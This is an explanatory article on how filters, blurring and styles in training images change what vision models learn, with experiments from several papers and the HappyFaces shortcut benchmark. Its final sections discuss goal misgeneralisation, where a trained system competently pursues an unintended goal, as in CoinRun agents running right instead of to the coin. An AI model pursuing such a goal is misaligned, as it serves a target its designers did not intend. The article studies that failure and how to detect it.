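Much of the information about identity survives in the embedding, even for badly warped faces. For the five worst filters from each app, Ozturk and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise the filter from the embedding *e*. For each filter, they then trained a linear transformation

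$$\hat e=We+b$$

to bring the filtered face's embedding as close as possible to that of the original. If a filter moves all faces in roughly the same direction, subtracting that movement is enough to undo it. They trained on 700 people and tested on 200 others.

The next table gives the share of same-person pairs that the recogniser wrongly rejected when set to accept one in 10,000 pairs of different people.

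| App | Before | After the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 21.7% | 1.5% |
| Snapchat | 75.6% | 39.1% |
| Meitu | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Pitu | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The paper prints these rates as 0.217%, 0.756% and so on, but they are probably fractions with a percent sign added by mistake, in which case 0.217% would mean 21.7%. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, accepting one stranger in 10,000 puts the threshold 3.72 standard deviations above the average score for strangers. With a *d*′ of 4.59, the average score for same-person pairs is only 0.87 standard deviations above that threshold. About 19% of those pairs should therefore fail, which is close to 21.7%.

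The transformation removed more than nine tenths of the wrong rejections for Instagram's worst filters and about half for Snapchat's. Meitu's and Pitu's filters had caused almost no wrong rejections to begin with. Each filter needs its own transformation, trained on pictures with and without the filter. The classifier that identifies the filter made no mistakes on Instagram's and Snapchat's, but it can recognise only filters it has already learned. If an app released a new face-warping filter every week, developers would have to train a new transformation and update the classifier each time.

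## What does a model learn about people from filtered pictures?

Developers often blur faces in photographs to protect the people in them. A model trained on these pictures can name objects almost as well as one trained on unfiltered pictures, but it may be much worse at finding people in ordinary photographs. This depends mostly on how much of each person the filter hides and on whether the test pictures have the same filter. Some networks trained on blurred faces contain units that respond to clear faces.

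### ImageNet with blurred faces

Only three of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), but people appear next to the objects in many other classes. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) searched 1.43 million of the dataset's pictures for faces. Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face detector, drew boxes around the faces, and Mechanical Turk workers corrected the boxes. The search found 562,626 faces, in 17% of the pictures.

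The group trained 15 networks on three versions of the collection and tested each network on the version it had trained on. Accuracy averaged 70.0% on the original pictures, 69.4% with blurred faces and 69.1% with a grey box over each face.

Blurring faces lowered accuracy much more for a few classes than for others. Top-5 accuracy fell by 8.7 points for masks and 8.9 points for harmonicas, because people wear or hold these objects at the face. Across all classes, the drop grew from 0.3 points where the blur covered less than 1% of the picture to 4.0 points where it covered at least 8%.

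Other large changes had little to do with faces. After blurring, top-1 accuracy fell by 12.8 points for Eskimo dogs and rose by 16.9 points for Siberian huskies, although most pictures of either breed contain no people. The breeds look so similar that which one a network predicts is almost arbitrary, and top-5 accuracy hardly changed for either. A big change in a single class is therefore weak evidence that a filter removed something useful.

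The test pictures had the same filter as the training pictures, which could hide some of the harm. Suppose a network learned that several blurred patches above a net usually mean "volleyball". The test pictures would contain the same patches, so relying on them would raise the network's score. The experiment doesn't measure how well the networks would do on photographs with clear faces.

### Hidden people in training, visible people in the test

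In *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023) tested networks on unaltered photographs from two collections of street scenes, Cityscapes and BDD100K, and from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. On the street scenes, the networks had to outline people and other objects. On COCO, they had to find people and mark keypoints on their bodies, such as shoulders, knees and eyes.

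For each collection, the researchers blurred either the faces or the whole bodies in the training pictures, covered them in grey, or replaced them with artificial ones. The table gives average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a network finds people accurately with few false alarms.

| Training pictures | Cityscapes, outlines of people | BDD100K, outlines of people | COCO, body keypoints |
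|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.0 | 32.0 | 65.2 |
| Faces blurred | 34.9 | 31.7 | 53.5 |
| Faces covered | 34.9 | 31.4 | 52.0 |
| Faces replaced | 35.0 | 31.6 | 60.6 |
| Bodies blurred | 2.1 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| Bodies covered | 0.7 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Bodies replaced | 20.3 | 12.8 | 15.6 |

Hiding faces made almost no difference to how well the networks outlined pedestrians in the street scenes, but it lowered their COCO score for marking keypoints, such as eyes and noses, by 12 to 13 points. Part of the difference may be that marking keypoints requires a face and outlining a pedestrian doesn't. The networks also missed or misplaced whole people, since blurring faces lowered their COCO score on the simpler task of drawing a box around each person from 55.7 to 50.3.

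Hukkelås and Lindseth think the effect of blurring faces depends more on the pictures than on the task. Their face detector found a face for 64% of the people in COCO's training pictures, compared with 25% in Cityscapes and 7% in BDD100K, where people are often far away or facing in another direction. Most of the faces in the street scenes are also tiny, so blurring them changes very little of what the network learns from.

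To check this, the researchers trained a network to outline objects in COCO images with the faces covered. Its bounding-box score fell by 6.7% of its original value, compared with 10.4% in the keypoint experiment. They call the drops similar, which supports their explanation, but the difference suggests that the task may matter somewhat too.

The drop probably occurred because the networks learned to use a blurred or grey patch as a sign of a person, and the test pictures had no such patches. This would also explain why classification on ImageNet appeared to suffer so little, since there the patches were present in both training and testing.

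#### Replacing people instead of blurring them

The replacement method, DeepPrivacy2, deletes the face and uses an image generator to fill the gap from the surroundings. The generator never receives the original face, so the method hides it as thoroughly as a grey box does. On COCO, replacing faces lowered keypoint accuracy by 4.6 points, compared with 11.7 for blurring.

Some of the remaining loss may come from eyes and noses that no longer match the positions marked in the training data. The generated faces were also only 128 pixels wide. Using a sharper generator for the 14,688 largest faces raised the score slightly, from 60.6 to 60.8. On COCO, deeper networks lost relatively more accuracy from the artificial faces than shallower networks did.

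Artificial bodies were much better than blurred ones but still poor. Many had visible defects, and others didn't fit the lighting of the scene. Adjusting the bodies to match the colours around them raised the Cityscapes score only from 20.3 to 21.5.

The damage was mostly limited to detecting people. In a separate Cityscapes experiment, the researchers hid the bodies and left pedestrians out of the detection task. The network recognised cars, buses, trucks, trains and motorcycles as well as before. It got worse only at bicycles and their riders, probably because these overlap with people in the pictures. A developer who only wants to detect vehicles could therefore hide pedestrians with little loss of accuracy.

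### Face units in networks that trained on blurred faces

Yang and colleagues published their networks, which gave other researchers a chance to look inside them. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduces a method called MILAN that describes in words what a unit of a network responds to. The study includes an audit of 12 networks trained on blurred ImageNet and their counterparts trained on the ordinary version. The audit worked as follows:

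1. For each unit, collect the 15 pictures that activate it most, and mark the areas where it responds strongly.
2. Have a captioning model propose descriptions of what these areas have in common. The model learned to do this from about 60,000 descriptions that people had written for 20,000 units.
3. Choose the description *d* with the highest score, where *E* is the set of marked areas:

$$\log p(d\mid E)-0.2\,\log p(d)$$

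4. Pick out the units whose description contains "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" or "mouth", and look at their pictures to decide whether they really respond to human faces.

The second term in the formula lowers the score of phrases that suit many units. In an invented example, the captioning model gives "faces" a probability of 10% for a set of areas and "women's faces" 8%. Across all units, "faces" has a probability of 5% and "women's faces" 0.2%. The scores are −1.70 and −1.28, so the method chooses "women's faces", the more specific description.

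When the researchers inspected the networks using unblurred pictures, they found 213 face units in the ordinary networks and 142 in those trained on blurred pictures, only a third fewer. Several of the 142 responded more strongly to women's faces or to Asian faces, though they also responded to other faces.

The total depends on the search, which would miss a face unit described as "people" because that description contains none of the five keywords. The manual check protects against the opposite error, where the captioning model describes a face that isn't there. Fifteen pictures give an incomplete idea of what a unit does, so one that seems to respond most to women's faces might be responding to long hair or make-up. The audit also did not test whether the networks use these units to classify pictures.

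#### Why the face units survived

The audit doesn't explain how a network could learn about clear faces from blurred ones, but there are several plausible routes.

Two graduate students checked 500 pictures from the ten ImageNet classes with the most detected faces and found 19 faces that both the detector and the workers had missed. These classes were chosen because they were difficult, so the overall rate is probably lower. But even one missed face for every hundred found would leave about 5,600 unfiltered faces in ImageNet.

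Blurring also leaves some information in the picture. In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016), McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov trained networks on faces blurred with YouTube's tool. The networks identified more than half of the blurred faces from a set of 40 people, where guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. If blurred faces keep enough detail to tell people apart, a model may well be able to learn from them what a face looks like.

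A model could also learn about human faces from pictures of animals, whose faces stayed mostly clear. Networks can mistake animal faces for human ones. In 50 pictures of gorillas, Rekognition marked 32 human faces that weren't there, and in 50 pictures of Bernese mountain dogs it marked 20. ImageNet has many pictures of dogs and other animals, and a unit that learned from them to detect two eyes above a nose could respond to people as well.

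Running the same audit on the networks trained with grey boxes would help separate these explanations. A grey box hides the face completely, so if those networks had just as many face units, the information left by blurring could not be the main reason for them.

Filtering a concept out of the training data is therefore harder than hiding its most obvious part. Cao and colleagues found something similar with written words. Blurring the words protected CLIP against misleading labels much less than removing the pictures that contained them.

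Yang and colleagues found that blurring the faces in ImageNet hardly hindered networks overall from learning about faces later. They took eight networks trained on ImageNet and trained them further on 5,000 clear portraits of celebrities, to recognise attributes such as smiling or wearing glasses. Average precision was 53.1 for the networks that started with ordinary ImageNet and 53.6 for those that started with blurred faces. The ordinary ResNet50 did unusually badly, and without ResNet50 the averages are 54.6 and 54.0. AlexNet and ShuffleNet lost 3 to 5 points from the blurring.

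### Painted people and their emotions

A painting or cartoon effect keeps the person visible but changes how they look. In *Smell and Emotion*, Patoliya, Zinnen and colleagues (2024) hoped that such an effect would help networks recognise the emotions of people in historical artworks. They used a style-transfer program to repaint photographs in the styles of random artworks. The photographs came from EMOTIC, a collection of 23,571 images in which people are labelled with 26 kinds of emotion.

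They trained two networks on the original photographs and two on the repainted ones, and tested all four on 100 artworks. Each network combined information about the person's body with information about the whole scene. The table gives average precision for the emotions.

| Network | Trained on photographs | Trained on repainted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 15.05 | 12.28 |
| ResNet-50 | 13.49 | 13.93 |

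The repainted pictures made the smaller network worse and the larger one slightly better. The networks also estimated three general qualities of each person's emotion, such as how pleasant it was, and the repainted pictures slightly reduced both networks' errors. With only 100 test pictures and mixed results, the experiment doesn't establish whether repainting helps or harms. Other changes to the setup had effects of a similar size. For example, changing the pictures used to pretrain one part of ResNet-50 lowered its score on the artworks from 13.33 to 10.22.

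Patoliya and colleagues suggest that style transfer destroyed facial details, but they did not test this. Networks trained on repainted photographs scored about 23.5 on other repainted photographs, while networks trained and tested on ordinary photographs scored roughly 26 to 27. The repainted pictures therefore kept much of the information the networks needed. A more likely problem is that a photograph with painted textures still differs from a real painting in its poses, clothes and composition. Facial detail could still matter, since the networks may have relied more on the body and the scene.

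### Learning from cartoons alone

Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *VolDoGer*, provide a more direct test of what carries over from drawings to photographs. They took a set of captioned sports photographs, most of which presumably show people, and made cartoon, pencil and oil-painting versions:

1. GPT-4o wrote a detailed description of each photograph and adapted it to the chosen style.
2. DALL-E 3, an image generator, drew a new picture from the description.
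3. GPT-4o compared the new picture with the photograph and had it redrawn if important content was missing.
4. GPT-4o reworded the original captions to go with the new picture.

Each style had about 2,700 training pictures. The table shows BLEU scores for a captioning model with a vision transformer as its image encoder. BLEU measures how many words and short phrases a caption shares with the reference captions.

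| Trained on | Photographs | Cartoons | Pencil drawings | Oil paintings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 44.7 | 21.3 | 16.8 | 13.0 |
| Cartoons | 21.6 | 42.5 | 31.5 | 30.7 |
| Cartoons, pencil and oil | 21.2 | 44.1 | 44.1 | 47.3 |
| Photographs, cartoons and pencil | 46.5 | 42.8 | 42.5 | 34.1 |

The model trained only on cartoons scored half as high on photographs as on cartoons. Adding pencil drawings and oil paintings to its training did not improve its score on photographs, but adding photographs did. The model trained on photographs, cartoons and pencil drawings described photographs slightly better than the one trained on photographs alone, but it also had three times as many training pictures, which may explain the difference.

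The scores understate what the cartoon model learned, because the captions changed along with the pictures. People wrote the captions for the photographs, while GPT-4o reworded those for the drawings. A model trained on GPT-4o's wording could describe a photograph correctly and still get a low BLEU score for using different words.

Another measure, METEOR, accepts synonyms and gives more weight to how much of the reference caption the answer covers. By this measure, the cartoon model scored almost the same on photographs (21.8) as on cartoons (23.4). The model trained on photographs was still better on photographs, at 28.0, but fell to 15.1 on cartoons. So at least part of the cartoon model's apparent failure seems to come from wording.

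Some mistakes, however, were clearly about content. Choi and colleagues show captions that a model trained on photographs wrote for pictures in other styles. It correctly described similar photographs as soccer games, but described the restyled scenes as baseball, frisbee or people standing on a building. All three captions mention people, so the model could apparently still recognise drawn people, but not what they were doing. Three examples are too few to show how often this happens.

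#### When a new style makes the label wrong

Redrawing a picture can also change the facts in it. Choi and colleagues made a second dataset with yes-or-no questions and used GPT-4o to check whether the original answer still fitted each new picture. GPT-4o changed the answer for 127 of the 340 cartoon test questions. The researchers judged 26 of these changes wrong, partly because GPT-4o tended to answer "no" to subjective questions, such as whether a man was happy.

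Most of the changes were still worth making. When the researchers kept the photographs' answers for the cartoon training pictures, accuracy on cartoons fell from 75.2% to 71.2%. Restyling had in effect added wrong labels to the data. An ordinary cartoon filter should cause fewer such errors, because it edits the existing picture and cannot easily turn two cups into four. It could still make a label wrong if the label depends on fine detail, such as a slight smile.

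### What this suggests about cartoon filters

None of these experiments applied a cartoon effect to only the people in photographs, so any conclusion about that case is an inference. The COCO results suggest that if every person in the training data had the effect and nothing else did, a detector would learn to use it as a sign of a person and would miss some people without it. If the effect also enlarged the eyes or narrowed the jaw, the detector might learn the wrong facial proportions too.

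The captioning results suggest that keeping ordinary photographs in the training data would prevent much of the loss. They don't show how many photographs are needed, because the mixture in the table was one-third photographs.

A direct test could follow the procedure that Hukkelås and Lindseth used for blurring. A researcher could apply a cartoon effect to the people in COCO's training pictures, train a detector on them and test it on unaltered photographs. To separate two possible causes of any drop in performance, the researcher could train another detector with the effect over the whole picture. The effect would no longer mark out the people, so any remaining drop would have to come from the way it changed their appearance or their surroundings.

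## If a caption or filter always matches the label in training, which does the model learn?

A classifier could predict the training labels perfectly from either the caption or filter or the object itself, so the labels don't determine which one it learns. In experiments, networks tend to learn whichever feature is easier to pick up, which may not be the one the developer intended.

*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* (2022) describes HappyFaces, a simple example built by the company Aligned AI. Each picture shows a face with a word written on it. In the labelled training pictures, smiling faces always have the word HAPPY and unsmiling faces always have SAD. A network could therefore learn to predict the label from either the expression or the word.

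| Picture | Expression rule | Text rule | In the labelled training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, HAPPY | happy | happy | Yes |
| Not smiling, SAD | sad | sad | Yes |
| Smiling, SAD | happy | sad | No |
| Not smiling, HAPPY | sad | happy | No |

Suppose the developer wants to classify expressions. The text rule and the expression rule both score 100% on the training pictures. On a test with equal numbers of all four combinations of word and expression, the text rule scores 50%, and it scores 0% on the pictures where the two conflict. If the developer had wanted to classify the words instead, the expression rule would get the same scores.

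More training pictures with the same pattern would not distinguish a network that uses the word in the caption from one that uses the face. If both give the labelled class a probability of 99%, each has a loss of 0.01 on every picture. Held-out pictures with the same pattern cannot distinguish them either. A search for wrong labels would find nothing, because every label is right.

To find out which rule a network has learned, a researcher has to separate the two features. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) puts a coloured border around each training picture, with one colour per class, then tests the network on pictures with the right border, pictures with no border, and plain grey images with a border. A network that classifies the grey images correctly must be using the border. The feature can also vary by degree. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious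 Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), photographs of faces carry a watermark whose opacity is correlated with whether the person is smiling.

### What tips a network towards one rule

The printed word HAPPY looks much the same in every picture, while smiles differ from person to person. If a network learns the word first, it soon gets little training signal for learning the expression. With cross-entropy loss, the size of the gradient on the correct class's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network already gives that class. With two classes, *p* starts at about 0.5. Once the word has raised *p* to 0.99, the gradient is 50 times smaller.

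An experiment in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) fits this explanation. Each picture combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph of a vehicle. In training, a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck. The test pictures mixed digits and vehicles freely, and the correct label was the vehicle. Ordinary training and two methods designed to resist shortcuts all did no better than 50%. Random guessing would score 50%, but so would a network that looked only at the digit, which is the more likely explanation for networks trained on this data.

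A network can learn to use several cues together. Lee and colleagues also trained several models independently on points in three dimensions, where each coordinate could help to predict the label. The models used a roughly equal mix of all three coordinates. If the word on a HappyFaces picture were small and faint, a network might use both the word and the face. Its answer for a smiling face marked SAD would then depend on which was clearer in that picture.

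Pretraining could also affect which feature the classifier learns. Written words can already mislead a trained CLIP model, so a classifier built on its image encoder would start with a usable text feature. Aligned AI predicts that a typical network will rely on the word in HappyFaces because the word is more prominent, but a different font or a pretrained face recogniser might change the result.

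### If a few pictures break the pattern

When the word and the expression conflict in some labelled pictures, the labels of those pictures are evidence of which rule is right. Suppose a version of HappyFaces has 1,000 smiling faces with HAPPY, 1,000 unsmiling faces with SAD, and 100 of each conflicting kind, all labelled by expression. Going by the word gives the right label for 2,000 of the 2,200 pictures, or 91%. A network that relies mostly on the word can therefore still get a low average loss, but no longer a perfect one.

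Balancing the groups removes the advantage of the text rule:

1. Record both the expression and the word for every training picture, which gives four groups.
2. Find the smallest group, here 100 pictures.
3. Discard pictures at random from the other groups until all have 100. Alternatively, keep everything but draw each conflicting picture ten times as often as each matching one.
4. Train as usual.

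Predicting the label from the text is now correct only half the time. Balancing the classes alone would change nothing, because there are already 1,100 smiling and 1,100 unsmiling faces.

Another remedy keeps all the pictures and changes what training tries to minimise. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) calculates the average loss in each group *g* and minimises the largest:

$$L=\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell_i$$

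where *n<sub>g</sub>* is the number of pictures in the group and *ℓ<sub>i</sub>* is the loss on picture *i*. If the text rule gives a loss of 0.1 on matching pictures and 3 on conflicting ones, the ordinary average is only 0.36, while the worst-group loss is 3. In practice, the method repeatedly raises the weight of groups with a high loss, so the network has to improve on the conflicting pictures.

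Both remedies require someone to record the word or filter in every training picture. A method called JTT avoids this by training once, finding the pictures the network got wrong, and training again with more weight on them. In HappyFaces, these would mostly be the conflicting pictures. Co-teaching does the opposite and would probably leave out a smiling face marked SAD as a labelling mistake. A developer whose data has both problems could easily make one worse while fixing the other.

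### Tying a painting style to a class

In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) tested these remedies on shortcuts created by filters. They took 12 collections of pictures, including birds, aircraft, plant diseases and sports, and repainted 20 classes from each in 20 styles. This gave 400 combinations of class and style per collection, or 4,800 in all. The repainting program does roughly the reverse of Wu and colleagues' repair for Instagram filters, which removes a style. In every style they kept, a classifier's accuracy was more than 80% of its accuracy on the original pictures.

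For each experiment, the group chose *K* classes and *K* styles and paired each class with one style. They kept all the training pictures for the matching pairs but only a share *μ* of the pictures for every other combination. The validation and test sets were balanced. They compared seven training methods:

| Method | What it does | Needs group labels in training |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | Minimises the average loss, as in ordinary training | No |
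| JTT | Trains again with emphasis on the hard pictures | No |
| SUBY | Discards pictures until the classes are equal | No |
| RWY | Draws more often from small classes | No |
| SUBG | Discards pictures until the groups are equal | Yes |
| RWG | Draws more often from small groups | Yes |
| DRO | Minimises the loss of the worst group | Yes |

The main measure was worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and style where the model does worst. On HappyFaces, a model that classified images only by their text would have a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

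Simple balancing did about as well as the more complicated methods. SUBY and RWY roughly matched JTT, while SUBG and RWG were competitive with DRO. SUBG was the best method on average when there were many groups, even though it throws away most of the data. Mussard and colleagues think DRO puts too much weight on small or noisy groups, which SUBG avoids by keeping the balance fixed. Group labels helped most when *μ* was small, and SUBG sometimes led by a wide margin in those cases. All the methods performed similarly when *μ* was larger.

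#### Does variety protect against shortcuts?

Ordinary training compared much better with the other methods when there were more classes and styles. With 12 of each, its worst-group accuracy was close to theirs on most collections, and methods without group labels did not significantly beat it on any of the eight tested. Mussard and colleagues suggest that a network relies less on style when it sees more varied examples of each class.

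There is a simpler explanation for at least part of this. If the classes are the same size, a rule that looks only at the style is right for this share of the training pictures:

$$\frac{1}{1+(K-1)\mu}$$

With *μ* at 10%, the share is 91% for two classes, 77% for four, 59% for eight and 48% for twelve. These figures are approximate because the classes in the experiments differed in size. The shortcut becomes less reliable as classes are added, so networks should use it less even if variety has no effect of its own. A fairer comparison would reduce *μ* as *K* rises, to about 0.9% for twelve classes, to keep the share at 91%.

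Worst-group accuracy also becomes harder to interpret, since twelve classes and twelve styles make 144 groups. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in every group and it is tested on ten pictures from each, any given group has about a 3% chance of scoring 50% or less. The chance that at least one group scores that low is about 12% with four groups, but 99% with 144. The model would then appear to do badly on some group even though it is equally accurate on all of them.

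On the harder collections, worst-group accuracy approached zero while overall accuracy stayed fairly high. This made worst-group accuracy a poor guide for choosing training settings. In tests of SUBG on a collection of textures, Mussard and colleagues got a better final worst-group accuracy when they chose settings by the average accuracy of the three worst groups, as long as *K* was at least four. All seven methods used group labels to choose settings, so even those that trained without group labels depended on them.

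### Learning two rules and asking a person

None of these remedies can solve the original HappyFaces problem, because its labelled data contains no conflicting pictures to keep or reweight. Aligned AI also supplies unlabelled pictures with all four combinations of word and expression. These show that the word and the expression don't always match, but not which of the two the labels refer to.

Lee and colleagues use such pictures in a method called DivDis (Diversify and Disambiguate):

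1. Build a network with a shared body and two separate outputs, or heads. Train both heads to predict the labels of the labelled pictures.
2. At the same time, run the unlabelled pictures through the network and penalise the heads if one head's answers predict the other's.
3. If necessary, add a penalty that prevents a head from giving the same answer to every unlabelled picture.
4. Find the unlabelled pictures on which the heads disagree most, and ask a person to label a few of them.
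5. Keep the head that agrees with the person more often.

For HappyFaces, one head ideally learns the word and the other learns the expression. A person then only has to label a smiling face marked SAD as "happy" or "sad".

The penalty in step 2 is the mutual information between the heads' answers *a* and *b*:

$$I=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

If both heads classify by the word and half the pictures carry the word HAPPY, *I* is ln 2, or 0.69. If one head classifies by the word and the other by the face, and all four combinations of word and expression are equally common, *I* is 0. Lee and colleagues chose this penalty over rewarding disagreement because one head could use the same word as the other and always output the opposite label.

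DivDis scored over 75% on the digits and vehicles, where the other methods had scored 50%. Lee and colleagues also tested it on a version of Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In their labelled training data, waterbirds always appeared over water and land birds over land.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two independently trained networks | 34.8% |
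| The same, with a few labels to choose between them | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Choosing between two independent networks barely helped, presumably because both had learned the background. DivDis used four labelled pictures from the new mixture and beat two other retraining methods that used 128.

DivDis did less well on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, when the labelled data included some exceptions. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for JTT. But JTT needed group labels to choose its settings. Without them, its accuracy fell to 40.6%, while DivDis stayed at 55.0%.

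### When conflicting pictures are rare

How well DivDis works depends heavily on the mix rate, which is the share of unlabelled pictures in which the features conflict. With a mix rate of 10%, the word and the expression still agree in 90% of the unlabelled pictures. Two heads that had each learned one of these rules perfectly would have a mutual information of 0.37, and DivDis would penalise them for it. It would push them to disagree on half the pictures, although only a tenth contain a conflict. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* likewise finds that methods of this type are highly sensitive to the distribution of the data.

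Aligned AI's benchmark favors methods that need few images in which the text and expression conflict. Each method must produce both an expression classifier and a text classifier. A method can score 75% without learning expressions, because two copies of the text classifier would get 100% on the words and 50% on the expressions. Aligned AI reported that its own method, then unpublished, scored 92.5% at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 90.3% over mix rates from 0% to 30%.

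Researchers from Aligned AI and several universities later published a method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, replace the demand for independence with an assumed minimum mix rate. If it is 10% and there are 1,000 unlabelled pictures, the method does the following, in simplified form:

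1. Find the 50 pictures for which the heads are most likely to answer "happy" and "sad" respectively, and the 50 for which they are most likely to answer the other way round.
2. Train the heads to give those conflicting answers more confidently.
3. Leave the other 900 pictures out of this part of the loss.
4. Repeat with the updated heads, which may now select different pictures.

The heads therefore build on small existing differences between them, and nothing forces them to disagree about a smiling face marked HAPPY. In tests on six datasets with perfectly matched features, ACE did best at a mix rate of 10% with an assumed minimum of 10%. An assumed minimum of 50% worked best when the true rate was 50% or more, but worked badly when it was lower.

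Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on ordinary Waterbirds, whose training data has some birds over the wrong background, but they did not include HappyFaces. "ACE 0.5" assumes a minimum mix rate of 50%, and the D-BAT method rewards the heads for disagreeing about every unlabelled picture.

| Method | Birds, average | Backgrounds, average | Birds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
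| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

ACE 0.5 was much better than DivDis at learning the background as a separate rule. It led by only 3 points on the worst group of birds, and DivDis's result varied by about 8 points between runs, so its lead could be due to chance.

A developer who doesn't know the mix rate can try several minimum values and choose the highest one that doesn't sharply increase the loss on held-out data. Daniels and colleagues call their cut-off for a sharp increase "somewhat ad-hoc", and they knew the true mix rates when they set it. They also warn that heads can disagree for irrelevant reasons. In HappyFaces, one head might treat unlabelled pictures with dark backgrounds differently, as long as this didn't affect its answers on the labelled ones. Asking a person to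 choose a head would then help only if one of the heads had learned the intended rule.

### A small model of goal misgeneralisation?

Aligned AI designed HappyFaces to study a problem that could affect much more powerful systems. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that an AI system may pursue an undesired goal even when its designers specified the right one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues) distinguishes this from a loss of ability. A system that can't interpret a picture after its contrast changes has lost an ability, whereas a system with the wrong goal still acts competently.

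Aligned AI argues that a network reading HAPPY on an unsmiling face makes the second kind of mistake, because it reads well but reading was not its task. A more powerful system trained only with adults might face a similar ambiguity when it first encounters a baby. It should detect that its training fits more than one goal, identify the candidates, and ask a person which is right. HappyFaces reduces this to one round of retraining on unlabelled pictures and one question.

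In the video game CoinRun, an agent is rewarded for reaching a coin, which in training is always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin is somewhere else, ordinary agents mostly keep going right. *Alignment can improve generalisation through more robustly* reports that they did only slightly better than a baseline that moved and jumped to the right at random. An ACE agent that pursued both possible goals doubled this small advantage, and one that asked a person to choose between two images more than quadrupled it. The post also reports that ACE separated expression from colour in images where smiling faces always came with a red bar and frowning faces with a blue one, although colour is much easier to learn.

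These results support the claim that one answer from a person can resolve an ambiguity once a system has found the right candidate rules. Finding them is probably harder outside such tests. The designers of HappyFaces knew both of its rules and had pictures in which they conflict. The developers of a medical system might not know which features happened to match in its training data, and the first conflicting case might be a patient who needs an immediate decision.

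### Could simple clustering solve it?

One commenter on the HappyFaces post objected that the benchmark is really about sorting unlabelled pictures into groups, a standard problem called clustering, and suggested a simple solution:

1. Sort the unlabelled pictures into four clusters without using any labels.
2. Use the labelled pictures to identify the two clusters that match "smiling, HAPPY" and "not smiling, SAD".
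3. Build one classifier that adds the third cluster to the "happy" side and the fourth to the "sad" side, and another that does the reverse.

If the clusters are right, one classifier uses the word and the other uses the expression. The commenter didn't expect this version to win, because the first step ignores the labels, and recommended a clustering method that uses them. The commenter reported no experiment. At a mix rate of 10%, each conflicting combination might make up only 5% of the pictures, and a program that sorts them into four clusters could just as easily separate men from women or dark backgrounds from light ones.

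The objection does apply to how the newer methods work. ACE also relies on pictures forming groups with few examples in between, and it pushes the boundaries between classes into those gaps. This weakens the claim that a good score shows a general ability to extrapolate goals, though calling the task clustering doesn't make it easy. The commenter added that if clustering fails, a system prepared for every possible split may need more than two classifiers. Daniels and colleagues used two heads in all their experiments. Lee and colleagues trained 20 heads to classify points on a plane, and these covered the range of straight boundaries that fitted the labels. With real pictures, there are far more ways to fit the same labels.

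Another commenter asked what would stop someone from cropping the pictures so that one classifier saw only the word and the other only the face. Aligned AI replied that this would be cheating, since it uses a person's knowledge of what the two features are. The first commenter pointed out that a customer buying a safety product would want its makers to use that knowledge. Aligned AI accepted this for real products and described its benchmark as a toy model of a tool that would alert engineers to unforeseen splits between features. If the developers already know that a caption or watermark matches the label, cropping it out is easier.
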